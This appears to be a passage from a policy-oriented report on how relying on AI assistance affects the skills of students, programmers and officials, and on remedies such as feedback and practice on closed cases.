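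In a much smaller trial, 22 programmers worked with either an AI assistant or a human partner, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. The AI improved programmers' work only while they had it, and their performance fell more than that of programmers who had worked with a human partner.

Another study in the review used a mathematics platform where some practice problems were easy to paste into a chatbot and others, which relied on graphs, were not. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the easily pasted problems than on the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on the easily pasted type in supervised tests, where using AI would have been harder.

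AI may not always need to withhold answers. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation at once did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. An earlier trial with Turkish school students had favoured a tutor that gave hints, but that tutor also used guidance from teachers.

These results give an agency reason to worry about a trainee adjudicator who only ever edits AI drafts. They don't show how large the effect would be, because the studies did not follow officials or establish what happens over several years. More favourable summaries of the education research should also be read with care. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an audit found serious flaws in the research behind those findings.

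### Learning to work with AI

People may also get better at using AI, but most experiments have given them little chance to do so. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any participants who were told the right answer after each case.

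Berger and colleagues compared synergy, measured as Hedges' $g$, in experiments with and without this feedback. Synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its advice, the difference was larger, with synergy at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust.

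This evidence is promising but far from conclusive. The estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data on each successive case and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

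Practice on closed cases can give officials such signals, but what they learn applies to a particular version of the AI. After a major update, they may trust the new version in cases where only the old one was reliable, so the agency should give them new practice cases.

### What is known about remedies

Feedback is the most promising remedy, although the evidence for it is mostly correlational. The evidence on unaided practice is mixed. Walker and colleagues report no significant learning benefit from making college students attempt a task before getting AI help. In another experiment, students who had to answer first considered the AI less credible, but that doesn't show that they judged its answers better. Adding an AI tutor to a mathematics platform improved students' work on the practised material only when they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Overall,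 students did not improve significantly on a delayed test.

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether rotation, in which officials regularly work without AI, preserves their skills. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt it, because its 19 doctors' detection rate fell even though they did an average of 34 unaided examinations each in the three months after AI arrived. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better, and the Norwegian results are compatible with that.

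If the AI improves decisions, people whose cases are decided during periods of unaided work get worse decisions. An agency can avoid this by having officials practice on closed cases instead. To test whether the practice helps, it could randomly assign half of its officials to a monthly session of unaided cases with feedback. After six months, it could give all officials the same test files, some without AI and some with a wrong AI recommendation.
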